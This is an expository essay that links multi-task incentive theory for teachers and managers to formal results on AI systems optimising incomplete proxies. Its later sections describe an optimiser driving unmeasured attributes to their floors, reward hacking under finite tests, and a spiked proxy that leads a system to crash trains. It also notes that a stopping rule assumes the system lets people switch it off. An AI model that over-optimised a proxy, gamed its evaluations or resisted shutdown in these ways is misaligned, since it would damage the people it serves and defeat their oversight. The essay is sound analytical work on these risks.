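cos θ = (ρσVσP + 1) / √((σV² + 1)(σP² + 1))

In the example, a correlation of zero gives an angle of 60 degrees, not 90, because an extra hour still helps on average. Researchers have since used such angles to compare the reward functions of AI systems.

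### Noise and distortion together

With a risk-averse teacher, the joint surplus loses the same charge for noise as before, ½rb²σ², and the best rate, which Kaarbøe and Olsen take from Baker's 2002 paper, becomes

b* = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

Budde shows that the surplus at this rate is the product of three factors:

surplus = first-best surplus × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The last factor is the measure's precision, which depends on the noise but not on f. The reverse is true of the cosine.

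Suppose the board that values both tasks at 1 can use either of two measures. One responds equally to both tasks but has rσ² = 2. The other responds only to basic skills and has no noise. Each delivers 50% of first best, so the board has no reason to prefer either. Averaging the noisy measure over four independent exams cuts its variance to a quarter and raises its share to 80%, while the distorted measure would stay at 50% however many exams were averaged.

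A very precise measure can therefore deserve a very small weight, which is another of the puzzles Kaarbøe and Olsen list. But a small bonus in a real contract is not good evidence of distortion, because a lot of noise or a generous marking scale can also make the best rate low. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that with noise, the best rate first rises and then falls as the measure becomes more responsive to effort, with the turning point at |g| = √r σ. Above that point, the board can get the same effort with a lower rate, which exposes the teacher to less risk.

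*Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations*, a 1994 accounting paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, studied the same two defects. As Thiele restates their condition in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (2007), a measure is congruent if f = λg for some nonzero constant λ, which means the two arrows lie on one line. Feltham and Xie's model also lets the principal use several measures at once, and two distorted measures can combine into a congruent one. For example, 4 × (1, 0) − (3, −1) = (1, 1), so with no noise, a board that has both of the distorted scores above can reach first best by paying 4 per point on the first and charging 1 per point on the second.

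Noise quickly makes the first best unattainable. If each score carries independent noise with rσ² = 1, the best rates are about 0.38 and 0.08, and the surplus is 0.27, compared with 0.25 from the basic-skills score alone. Large rates of opposite sign would cancel the distortion but amplify the noise, so the board does better to accept most of the distortion. Thiele shows more generally that a principal with enough suitable measures can induce the first-best division of effort, but that doing so is efficient only if the same weights also make the combined measure as precise as possible.

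### Why a high correlation can mislead

A board choosing between tests might reasonably pick the one whose scores correlate best with how pupils do later in life. Baker's model shows why this can go badly wrong. Let a₁ be teaching for lasting understanding, a₂ coaching for the exam, and z the ability of that year's intake, and suppose that

true value = a₁ + z

score = a₂ + z

If z has a standard deviation of 10, and the two efforts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.99. But f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1) are at right angles, so the best rate is zero. At a rate of 1, the teacher adds a unit of coaching at an effort cost of 0.5, and the pupils gain nothing.

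In the example of the two teachers who moved all their hours to basic skills, the link between score and true value changed once the board started paying by the point. In this example, the correlation stays at 0.99 because every score rises by the same amount, so checking the data each year would not reveal the problem.

In Gibbons's business example, the measure is a division's accounting earnings and the goal is the firm's stock price. Booms and recessions move both, so they may correlate closely. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run.

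A score can also be almost uncorrelated with true value without being distorted. Suppose that true value and the score both equal a₁ + a₂ plus noise, and that the two noise terms are large and unrelated. The correlation will be close to zero, but the score is perfectly aligned with true value, and paying a risk-neutral teacher on it achieves first best. Only the noise in the score matters for the contract, because nobody's pay depends on the noise in true value.

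A better test is to change the rate and measure how the score and true value respond. Raising b by one unit raises the average score by |g|² and true value by f·g. The gain in true value per point of induced score is f·g/|g|², which is also the best rate for a risk-neutral agent. In the example with the intake this ratio is zero, although a comparison across years would suggest that each point comes with almost a full unit of value. Someone must still assess true value at least once, by a method too slow or too expensive to use in a contract. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke applied a related idea to records from job-training programmes, checking whether the link between measure and goal weakened once rewards depended on the measure.

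### The agent's costs

The main objection to the cosine is that it treats the tasks as equally costly to the agent and independent of each other. Gibbons says that his cost function rules out tasks that compete for attention, the case that worried Holmström and Milgrom.

Suppose writing is harder to teach, so the cost is ½a₁² + 2a₂², and each unit of either task is still worth 1. First best is one unit of basic skills and a quarter unit of writing, with a surplus of 0.625. Paying only for basic skills gives a surplus of 0.5, or 80% of first best. Paying only for writing gives 0.125, or 20%. Both measures make an angle of 45 degrees with true value, so the plain cosine, squared, would give 50% for both.

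Changing the units fixes the cosine. If the unit of writing is halved, each task costs ½ times the square of its effort, f becomes (1, ½), and the squared cosines become 80% and 20%. The angle is meaningful only in units that make the tasks equally costly, and the board has to know the teacher's costs to find those units.

Where tasks interact, changing the units is not enough. Budde's solution is to build the costs into the formula. If H is the matrix of cost interactions (the [Cᵢⱼ] of the 1991 model), then

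share = (f·H⁻¹g)² / ((f·H⁻¹f)(g·H⁻¹g))

which goes back to cos²θ when costs are equal and independent. In Budde's example, only one of two complementary tasks has any value, but the measure responds to both. The plain cosine gives 50% and the true share is 75%, because the agent would do some of both anyway. Budde describes the new formula as the squared cosine of the angle between the effort the principal wants and the effort the principal gets. That holds only if one measures lengths and angles by cost as well. The ordinary angle between those two efforts would give 90%.

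The same formula applies to teachers whose tasks compete and to teachers whose tasks complement each other. The table gives shares of the largest possible gain over a fixed wage for a risk-neutral teacher.

| Teacher's costs | Value of a unit of basic skills, writing | Task the score responds to | Share by the plain cosine | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1, 1 | Basic skills | 50% | 50% |
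| Writing four times as costly | 1, 1 | Basic skills | 50% | 80% |
| Writing four times as costly | 1, 1 | Writing | 50% | 20% |
| Complements (C₁₂ = −½) | 1, 1 | Basic skills | 50% | 75% |
| Substitutes (C₁₂ = ½) | 1, 1 | Basic skills | 50% | 25% |
| Substitutes (C₁₂ = ½) | 1, 2 | Basic skills | 20% | 0% |

The last row shows the teacher for whom a fixed wage was best. The angle between the score and true value is exactly 90 degrees when the formula accounts for how the tasks compete. Without that adjustment, the angle is 63 degrees, which would make the score look poor but usable.

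One can always redefine interacting tasks as independent ones and use the ordinary cosine, but Budde doubts that this helps anyone understand a job. In his example, one redefined task is the difference between the two original ones, so doing more of it means doing less of something else.

When performance measures are noisy, the best one also depends on the agent's costs. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compares measures that have the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ², to find which produces the largest surplus. Schnedler proves that the congruent measure is sure to do so, whatever the principal values, only if all tasks are equally costly and independent. Otherwise the best measure is tilted toward the tasks that the agent finds easy. The published version, Schnedler (2008), *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting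 from B?*, reaches the same conclusion.

For the teacher who finds writing four times as costly as basic skills, and with a signal-to-noise ratio equal to r, the best measure gives writing only 0.4 of the weight of basic skills, although the board values them equally. It produces a surplus of 0.275, against 0.24 for the congruent measure. Even a measure that ignores writing does better than the congruent one, with a surplus of 0.25. In extreme cases the best measure can be almost at right angles to true value.

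The result is more a problem with the usual way of holding noise constant than with Baker's idea of alignment. The tilt disappears if the agent is risk-neutral. Schnedler traces it to the signal-to-noise ratio, which gives a measure's responses to hard and easy tasks equal weight, although the agent will do little of the hard ones. If one weights each response by how easily the agent can supply the effort, and compares measures with equal weighted ratios, the congruent measure is best again.

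Both corrections are hard to apply in practice because they require the agent's costs, which the agent knows better than the principal and, as Schnedler notes, has a strong incentive to misrepresent. Distortion therefore depends on the agent as well as the measure. Thiele shows that the ranking of measures can differ from one agent to another, so a principal may want different contracts for people doing the same job, or may prefer to hire someone whose abilities suit the available measure. For example, a score that responds only to basic skills achieves 80% of first best with a teacher who finds writing four times as hard as basic skills, but 20% with a teacher who finds basic skills four times as hard as writing.

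The best measure also depends on the other rewards the agent already faces. Kaarbøe and Olsen add career concerns, the wish to impress employers, to Baker's model and find that a distorted measure can produce a higher joint surplus than an aligned one. Suppose the head teacher reads pupils' essays, and ambition alone leads a teacher to add 0.8 units of writing. With both tasks worth 1 and equally costly, the board still wants one more unit of basic skills but only 0.2 more of writing. A score that responds only to basic skills captures 96% of the remaining gain, while one that responds equally to both captures 69%. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that the employer sometimes does better to promote strictly on the verifiable record. This risks passing over the most able candidate, but it removes the reason to chase signals that have little to do with true value.

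## What happens when an AI optimises a proxy that leaves attributes out

In Baker's model, the teacher eventually stops because each extra hour is more tiring than the last. An AI system doesn't tire, so it keeps optimising its stated objective as long as some change would raise it further. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such a system and identifies when an incomplete objective leaves the principal worse off than if the system had done nothing.

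### The model

A list s of L numbers describes the state of the world, one for each attribute the principal cares about. True value, U(s), rises whenever one attribute improves and the others stay the same. Attribute i cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ.

The attributes compete for a shared resource, such as money, land or people's attention. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C(s) is the amount of the resource the state uses minus the amount available. Because C rises with every attribute, once the resource is used up, one attribute can improve only if another gets worse.

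The principal cannot change the world directly or list everything it cares about, so it gives the system a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises with each included attribute and does not depend on the others. The system moves the world through feasible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint and the floors allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the path, so their main results hold for any method of optimisation.

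This model has no noise, hidden effort or pay. It also has no incentive strength, since doubling the proxy doesn't change which state maximises it.

### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 of the paper is that if the optimisation settles at some state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system has settled at s* and some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.
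2. Lower k by a small amount. The proxy does not change, because it does not mention k.
3. The new state uses less of the resource, so C is now strictly below zero.
4. Since C is continuous, there is room to raise some attribute that the proxy does mention, by a small enough amount that C stays at or below zero.
5. The proxy is now higher than it was at s*. But the system was meant to have pushed the proxy as high as it would go, so it cannot have settled at s*.

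The argument applies even when the proxy omits only one attribute. If a proxy includes 999 of 1,000 attributes, an AI optimising it still drives the remaining one to its minimum, however much the principal cares about it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Neth observes that the proof never assumes that true value rises with the attributes in the proxy. The proof therefore applies when a principal cares only about x but has the system optimise y because the two have moved together in the past. If x and y draw on the same resource, the system drives x to its minimum.

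Theorem 1 alone does not show that the principal is harmed. Suppose true value is U = s₁ + s₂, the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, and the proxy is s₁. If s₂ has a floor of −10, the system ends at (10, −10). If the floor is −100, it ends at (100, −100). The omitted attribute collapses, but true value is 0 in both cases, which is the highest feasible value. Each unit taken from s₂ adds one unit to s₁, and the principal values the two equally.

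### The same proxy with a different constraint

Keep U = s₁ + s₂ and change the constraint to

s₁ + e^s₁ + s₂ + e^s₂ ≤ 2

Because of the exponential terms, each extra unit of an attribute takes more of the resource than the last. At the best state, the resource must be equally productive in both uses, which requires s₁ = s₂. The resource runs out when both reach 0, so the best state is now (0, 0).

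Suppose the world starts with s₂ = 1 and s₁ at about −1.87, which together use up the resource. The system optimises s₁ alone, raising it by lowering s₂. Each row of the table is a stage on this path, and is the final state if s₂ cannot fall below its value in that row.

| s₂ (omitted) | s₁ (the proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.87 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| −2 | 1.04 | −0.96 |
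| −10 | 2.27 | −7.73 |
| −100 | 4.58 | −95.42 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises true value, which climbs from −0.87 to its maximum as s₁ rises from −1.87 to 0. Past that point the system is over-optimising, and the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. Between the last two rows, the system gives up 90 units of s₂ to gain 2.3 units of s₁. A person who saw both numbers would stop, but the system continues because the proxy includes only s₁.

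### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which this happens for every incomplete proxy. Suppose that, for every u, the states that are feasible when the floors are ignored and worth at least u to the principal form a compact set. Then for every incomplete proxy and every u, a low enough floor on any one omitted attribute guarantees that true value ends at or below u. The converse also holds.

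*Compact* here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction from a state in the set leads out of it, either because the resource runs out or because true value drops below u.

In the exponential example with u = −5, any feasible state worth at least −5 has e^s₁ + e^s₂ ≤ 2 − (s₁ + s₂) ≤ 7, so neither attribute can be above ln 7, or about 1.95. Since they add up to at least −5, neither can be below about −6.95. The set of these states is therefore bounded, and the same reasoning works for any other u. In the linear example, the states worth at least −5 form the strip −5 ≤ s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, which is unbounded.

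The box also shows why a low floor leads to loss. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so the proxy has a highest value on it. Suppose the floor of an omitted attribute k is lower than k ever gets in that set. Then k is above its floor at the state with the highest proxy, so the trade from the proof of Theorem 1 is available, lowering k a little and raising an attribute in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and is worth less than u. The same is true of the state a system reaches by maximising the proxy. With a floor below −6.95, optimising s₁ takes true value below −5, as the table shows.

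To prove the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact for some u. They then construct a proxy and a path along which the system raises that proxy as far as possible while true value keeps returning to at least u.

This shows only that at least one incomplete proxy is harmless, and others may still be ruinous. In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. The condition fails here, and a system that optimises y maximises true value wherever the floors are set. A system that optimises x instead pushes y to its floor. If that floor is −100, the system ends at x = 105, where true value is −95.

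### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check by inspection, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a condition that is easier to interpret. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the gain in true value per unit of the shared resource spent on that attribute. Their Proposition 1 is that the set is compact for every u if three things hold:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
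- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute.
- An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

In the exponential example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(1 + e^sᵢ), which falls towards zero as the attribute grows. At (2.27, −10), the sensitivity of s₁ is about 0.09 and that of s₂ is almost 1, so each unit of resource that the system moves from s₂ to s₁ destroys about ten times as much value as it creates. In the linear example, both sensitivities are 1 everywhere, so moving resources between attributes does not change the total value.

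The proof follows a straight line from a feasible state. If no attribute falls along the line, the resource runs out. Otherwise some attributes rise and others fall. The sensitivities of the rising attributes shrink towards zero, while those of the falling ones stay at least as high as at the start. Past some point, each unit of resource moved from the falling attributes to the rising ones lowers true value by at least a fixed amount, so true value eventually drops below any given level.

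This leaves a gap, because a set can be unbounded without containing an endless straight line, as the region between the curves y = x² and y = x² + 1 shows. Such a set cannot be convex, so the proof works if U is concave and C is convex, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only later in the paper. The proposition is still true as they state it. If we measure each attribute by the amount of resource it uses instead of in its original units, the constraint becomes a plain sum, and the slope of true value is the sensitivity, which never rises. U is then concave and C is convex, so the straight-line argument is enough.

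The condition means that people gain less and less from putting more of a limited resource into any one thing. This is plausible for most of what people value, but doubtful for attributes that are close substitutes, such as two brands of the same product, where leaving one out may do little harm.

### The recommender example

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for a website's users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a random or chronological ranking, which has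 high diversity and well-being. In their plot, true value rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises the proxy.

Their explanation for the fall is that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it meets them only in part. In the model, C must rise with every attribute, but the square of a number rises with the number only when it is positive. Below zero, lowering well-being further would use more attention, so a system that optimises the proxy would have no reason to do it. The example makes sense only if the floors are at zero or above.

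If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has all four attributes at 5 and is worth 20. Optimising the proxy takes diversity and well-being to 0 and revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each, which is worth 14.1. If the starting ranking has revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 7, it is worth 16. True value can then rise from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1, which leaves the site's users somewhat worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. Whatever the starting point, a proxy that weighs two attributes equally and omits the others cannot leave users below 14.1.

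The example would end in ruin only if we replaced the sum of squares with something like the exponential constraint and set the floor of well-being far below its starting level. That may be more realistic, since a website can harm its community as well as fail to help it, but the sum-of-squares example does not support this claim about communities.

### Why Baker's model gives waste and this one ruin

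Baker's teacher and this AI system both respond to a measure that ignores part of what matters, but the results differ greatly. The teacher put no effort into writing because the pay depended only on basic skills. The board therefore gained less than it could have, but it lost nothing it already had.

One reason is that the resource in the AI model is fully in use at the start or soon after, so further gains on the proxy have to come from reducing the omitted attributes. Baker's tasks are independent, so paying for one takes nothing from another. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher is in between. Pay for basic skills can draw time away from writing only until none is left, so the loss cannot exceed what the teacher was contributing before.

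The other reason is that nothing stops the system before it reaches the floor. Suppose the exponential example starts at (0, 0) and the optimiser gains 1 for each unit of s₁, but has a private penalty of ¼ for each unit by which it lowers s₂, comparable to a teacher's tiredness. At first, s₁ rises by one unit for each unit that s₂ falls, but this rate steadily declines, and the optimiser stops when lowering s₂ by a further unit would raise s₁ by less than ¼. It stops at about (1.2, −2.6), where true value is about −1.4, whether the floor is at −10 or −100. Without the penalty, true value would be −7.7 with the floor at −10 and −95 with the floor at −100.

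The board can also fall back on a fixed wage, but the principal in the AI model has no incentive rate to lower. It can choose only what goes into the proxy and whether to switch the system on, so any restraint must come from elsewhere, such as a penalty for changing the state of the world or a chance to revise the proxy.

Baker's framework can produce growing losses if the measure covers less and less of the job. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI systems that use tools. According to the paper, the aspects of good work multiply with every combination of tools, while the number of tests grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share that the tests cover shrinks towards zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, losses can be unbounded however large the covered share is, as long as the proxy omits at least one attribute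 and that attribute's minimum is low.

### Whether real floors are low enough

The main weakness of Theorem 2 as a warning is that it requires "a low enough floor". Neth gives an example with true value x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and floors at zero. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, but optimising x alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. The principal loses if the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gains slightly if it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a helpful proxy from a harmful one. Similarly, in the table above, any floor on s₂ higher than about −1.87 would leave the principal better off than at the start.

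A defender of the theorem could answer that a floor of zero can still be very bad. A fish stock cannot go below zero, but zero fish may be a disaster. Suppose true value is ln x + ln y with x + y ≤ 2. The best state is (1, 1), where true value is 0. Reducing y to 0.001 to raise x lowers true value to about −6.2, and true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. The harm depends on how bad things are at the floor, not on the floor's numerical value.

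Neth also thinks the condition is too strict, because it excludes any true value that has a worst case. Applying the function 1/(1 + e^−U) to the true value U in Neth's example puts every value between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank, and the same proxy leads to the same final state. But every feasible state is now worth at least 0, and the set of these states is unbounded, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. Whether a loss is "without limit" therefore depends on the scale used to measure value, and a principal who only ranks states has no such scale.

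Neth proposes two substitutes that avoid this difficulty. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy then leads to a state that is not best. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then leads to a state worse than the starting one. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. If no quantity of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant, maximising the number must eventually hurt the department's research.

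Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it does give people a question they can investigate, which is whether there is something outside the proxy whose complete loss no gain could make up for. It is also stricter than it needs to be. In the recommender example, the proxy does harm when the system starts from the state worth 16, yet Actual Balance fails because the other three attributes could in principle be worth 17.3 with well-being at 0. The system doesn't reach that state, since it also reduces diversity to 0. It is enough for the starting state to be worth more than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimums, and those states are worth at most 14.1.

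### Attributes that improve together

The model assumes that C rises with every attribute, so more of one always leaves less for the rest. This is false where one attribute helps to produce another. For example, healthy workers produce more, and a site whose users are miserable may lose them and get fewer clicks.

Such links protect the omitted attribute to some extent. Let true value be s₁ + s₂, where neither attribute can fall below zero, and let the resource constraint be s₁² + s₂² − s₁s₂ ≤ 3. Because of the product term, some s₂ reduces the resource needed for s₁. A system that optimises s₁ ends at (2, 1) rather than (√3, 0), because lowering s₂ further would use more of the resource. True value is then 3, or 87% of the best possible 3.46. Without the product term, optimising s₁ would achieve 71% of the best value possible under that constraint. Complementary tasks likewise raised the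 gain from a one-sided score in the teacher example.

The system maintains s₂ only as far as s₂ helps it produce s₁. In the example, s₂ ends at the level that best serves s₁, which is below the level the principal would choose. If the system found another way to produce s₁, it would have no reason to maintain s₂. For example, a factory that needs healthy workers has a reason to keep them healthy only until it can replace them with machines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could therefore accept the objection and still maintain that their model describes what happens once the joint improvements have run out.

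### Proxies that mention everything

A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that rise with every attribute the principal cares about but get the trade-offs between them wrong. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a true value of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

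One example is a restaurant whose AI system buys the ingredients and cooks. The restaurant's objective rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. A proxy can reward both attributes and still lead to the end of the frontier with the most meals possible and no customer satisfaction.

The recommender, with floors at zero, shows how much the weights matter:

| What the proxy adds up | True value at the end |
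|---|---|
| All four attributes, equal weights | 20.0 |
| All four, revenue counting double | 18.9 |
| Revenue, engagement quality and diversity | 17.3 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 14.1 |
| All four, revenue counting ten times as much | 12.8 |
| Revenue alone | 10.0 |

A complete list with moderately wrong weights does better than an incomplete one, but a complete list with badly wrong weights can do worse. Omission is the extreme case of underweighting. In the exponential example, a proxy that gives s₁ ten times the weight of s₂ leads to a true value of about −7, and one that gives it a hundred times the weight leads to about −97. In both cases the small weight on s₂ eventually stops the system without a floor, but if the proxy omits s₂, only the floor can stop it.

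Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match true value in almost every state. In one example, two trains approach a junction where an AI system controls two switches. Three of the four possible settings are safe and worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while the fourth causes a crash and is worth 0. If a proxy values the safe settings correctly but gives the crash a value of 1, a system that optimises it will crash the trains. When states are continuous, a proxy can overvalue an arbitrarily small region of them, so comparing it with true value at randomly sampled states can never rule out such an error.

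A proxy that is within ε of true value at every state is much safer. It overstates true value by at most ε at the state it ranks highest and understates it by at most ε at the truly best state, so choosing the proxy's favourite over the best state loses the principal at most 2ε. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, doubts that anyone could guarantee this accuracy in practice, because a larger error in one tiny region would break it.

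These results show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit this and call the spiked proxy unnatural. To estimate how likely a bad proxy is, they would need to know which objectives training tends to produce, and they see no neutral way to decide that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is stronger in one respect, because every incomplete proxy leads to the loss where compactness holds and the floors are low enough.

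### Stopping before the end

Both theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. Real systems have limited computing power and time, so they may stop earlier. In the table for the exponential example, a system that stopped after lowering s₂ from 1 to 0 would have reached the best possible outcome, even though its proxy includes only half of the attributes that matter.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that incompetence is fairly safe. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score of its camera images would rearrange the world, perhaps beyond recognition. They set a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and prove that a fully capable optimiser stays above it only if the proxy contains enough information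 about true value.

The minimum amount of information is the product of two factors: one that grows as good outcomes become rarer, and one divided by the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome. If, for example, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a phone camera uses for one photograph. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think that specifying one outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that a system might need millions of such specifications. How alarming the bound is depends on these guesses. The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about similar ones. They relax this assumption by grouping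 similar outcomes, and argue that it would not help much.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an optimiser that is penalised for deviating from the behaviour of an uninformed system. However little information the principal can convey, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than no optimisation, provided only that the uninformed behaviours the system could start from are not all equally good.

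That degree is hard to find. In the exponential example, the right place to stop is where s₂ reaches 0, but someone who sees only s₁ can't tell when that happens. Neth suggests the rougher rule of stopping when things start getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, not a measurement of every attribute. But the damage may appear late, or may have a cause unrelated to the system. The rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

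## Remedies that follow from the models

A principal who cannot make the performance measure complete can still change who owns the asset the agent works on, what else the agent may do, who does which task, how much the agent knows about the reward, and how long the agent pursues one objective before the principal revises it. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and most require the principal to know more than the measure shows.

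### Giving the agent the unmeasured asset

The manager of a fast-food store can spend time on selling or on upkeep, such as training staff and looking after equipment. Receipts are easy to measure, but changes in the store's value are hard to measure, and most accounts record an asset at its original cost minus depreciation on a fixed schedule. Whoever owns the store still gains or loses from those changes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal can therefore reward upkeep without measuring it by making the agent the owner.

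Holmström and Milgrom compare an employee, who works in a store that belongs to the firm, with an independent contractor, who owns the store. As in their remodelling example, all hours are equally tiring and the agent does some work unpaid. Suppose t₁ hours of selling and t₂ hours of upkeep cost the agent ½(t₁ + t₂ − 2)². Selling brings in 3t₁ − ½t₁², and upkeep adds 3t₂ − ½t₂² to the value of the store.

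An employee on a fixed wage works 2 units, which the firm splits equally between selling and upkeep, and the joint surplus is 5. Any reward for receipts leads the employee to spend all their time selling, which limits the surplus to at most 4.25, so a fixed wage is best for an employee. An owner with no reward for receipts spends all their time on upkeep, and the surplus is again at most 4.25. The owner starts to sell only when their share of receipts exceeds one sixth. An owner who keeps all the receipts works 3.33 units, divides them equally between the two tasks and reaches the first-best surplus of 6.33.

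The same person in the same store should therefore have no sales incentive as an employee and a very strong one as an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why franchisees have stronger incentives than the managers of company-owned stores. With a more general cost function, the employee's rate need not be zero, but it is always lower than the owner's.

Ownership exposes the agent to risk, because the agent's wealth now moves with the value of the store, which depends on much besides upkeep. In the example, the agent's ownership adds at most 1.33 to the surplus, and the risk premium is half of rσ², where σ² is the variance of the store's value. Once rσ² passes 2.67, the firm should own the store even if it can measure receipts perfectly. Noise in the receipts makes ownership by the agent even less attractive, because an agent who owns the store needs a high rate on receipts.

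In Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure each person's sales, because of team selling or costly record keeping. The amount of firm-specific training the job required, which a rival theory of the firm emphasises, was not a significant predictor. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the unmeasured asset is customers' goodwill. The pattern is consistent with their theory, but the study did not measure goodwill, so it does not show that goodwill was the reason.

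Ownership works only for things that an agent can own, which rules out the value of a pupil's education. The AI system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot own anything in the relevant sense, because its only objective is the proxy. Making it bear the losses on an omitted attribute would mean adding that attribute to the proxy, which the principal cannot do.

### Restricting what else the agent may do

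A principal can also protect a poorly measured task by forbidding the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that forbidding an activity is easier than limiting it. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

In their model, the agent works until another hour is no longer worth the pay, so total hours depend only on the rate of pay. Each hour of private business therefore takes an hour from the principal's task. Suppose an hour of a teacher's work is worth 1 to the school board, which pays 0.5 for it because the measure is noisy. During the school day, the teacher could also run errands, which are worth 2 an hour to the teacher for the first half hour and nothing after that. Or the teacher could tutor privately, which is worth 2.5 an hour for the first half hour and 0.6 an hour for the next three and a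 half hours.

The teacher does any activity for as long as it is worth more than 0.5 an hour. Errands take half an hour and are worth 1 to the teacher, while the board loses 0.5, so the board should allow them. Tutoring takes four hours and is worth 3.35 to the teacher, while the board loses 4, so the board should forbid it. Tutoring is worth more than errands for any given amount of time, but the board forbids it because the teacher would do too much of it. If the board could pay 0.7 an hour, the teacher would stop tutoring after half an hour and the ban would be unnecessary.

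Agents with stronger incentive pay should therefore have more freedom. When the performance measure is noisy, the best incentive rate is low and the principal should forbid more private activities. If performance can be measured perfectly, the agent can receive the full value of the work and do any private business that seems worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom infer that a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during working hours than a salaried official, and that people who work from home should have more of their pay tied to results. By the same reasoning, a bureaucracy's rigid rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

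A ban also prevents the good that the forbidden activity would have done in moderation. The first half hour of tutoring is worth 1.25 to the teacher, and the board loses only 0.5 from it, but the ban removes that half hour along with the rest.

This gives a second explanation for the electronics firms' choice between employees and independent agents. A salesperson whose sales are hard to measure may spend the day selling other manufacturers' products. If a firm can forbid this more easily for employees than for independent agents, poor measurement will again favour using employees. The findings on sales forces cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on ownership of goodwill.

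### Holding omitted attributes fixed

The counterpart for an AI system is to stop it from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. Proposition 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes that the system can reach only states in which every omitted attribute keeps its starting value. The proxy is the true value function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. It therefore equals true value in all of those states, and raising one raises the other.

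The result follows almost by definition, and the principal's gain depends on the starting state. In the exponential example, suppose the world starts at s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 0.67, where true value, s₁ + s₂, is about −0.33. These levels use up the whole resource, so s₁ can rise only if s₂ falls. A system that must keep s₂ at 0.67 therefore cannot raise s₁, although the state (0, 0) is feasible and better. If the world instead starts at (−1, −1), some of the resource is unused, so the system can raise s₁ to 0.67 without changing s₂, and true value rises from −2 to −0.33.

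A proxy with two attributes can leave more room for improvement. In the recommender example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a true value of 16. If the proxy includes revenue and diversity and the system holds the other two attributes fixed, it moves revenue and diversity to 5 each, and true value rises to 18. If the proxy instead includes revenue and engagement quality, the system can't improve the proxy, because there is no spare attention and the two are already equal.

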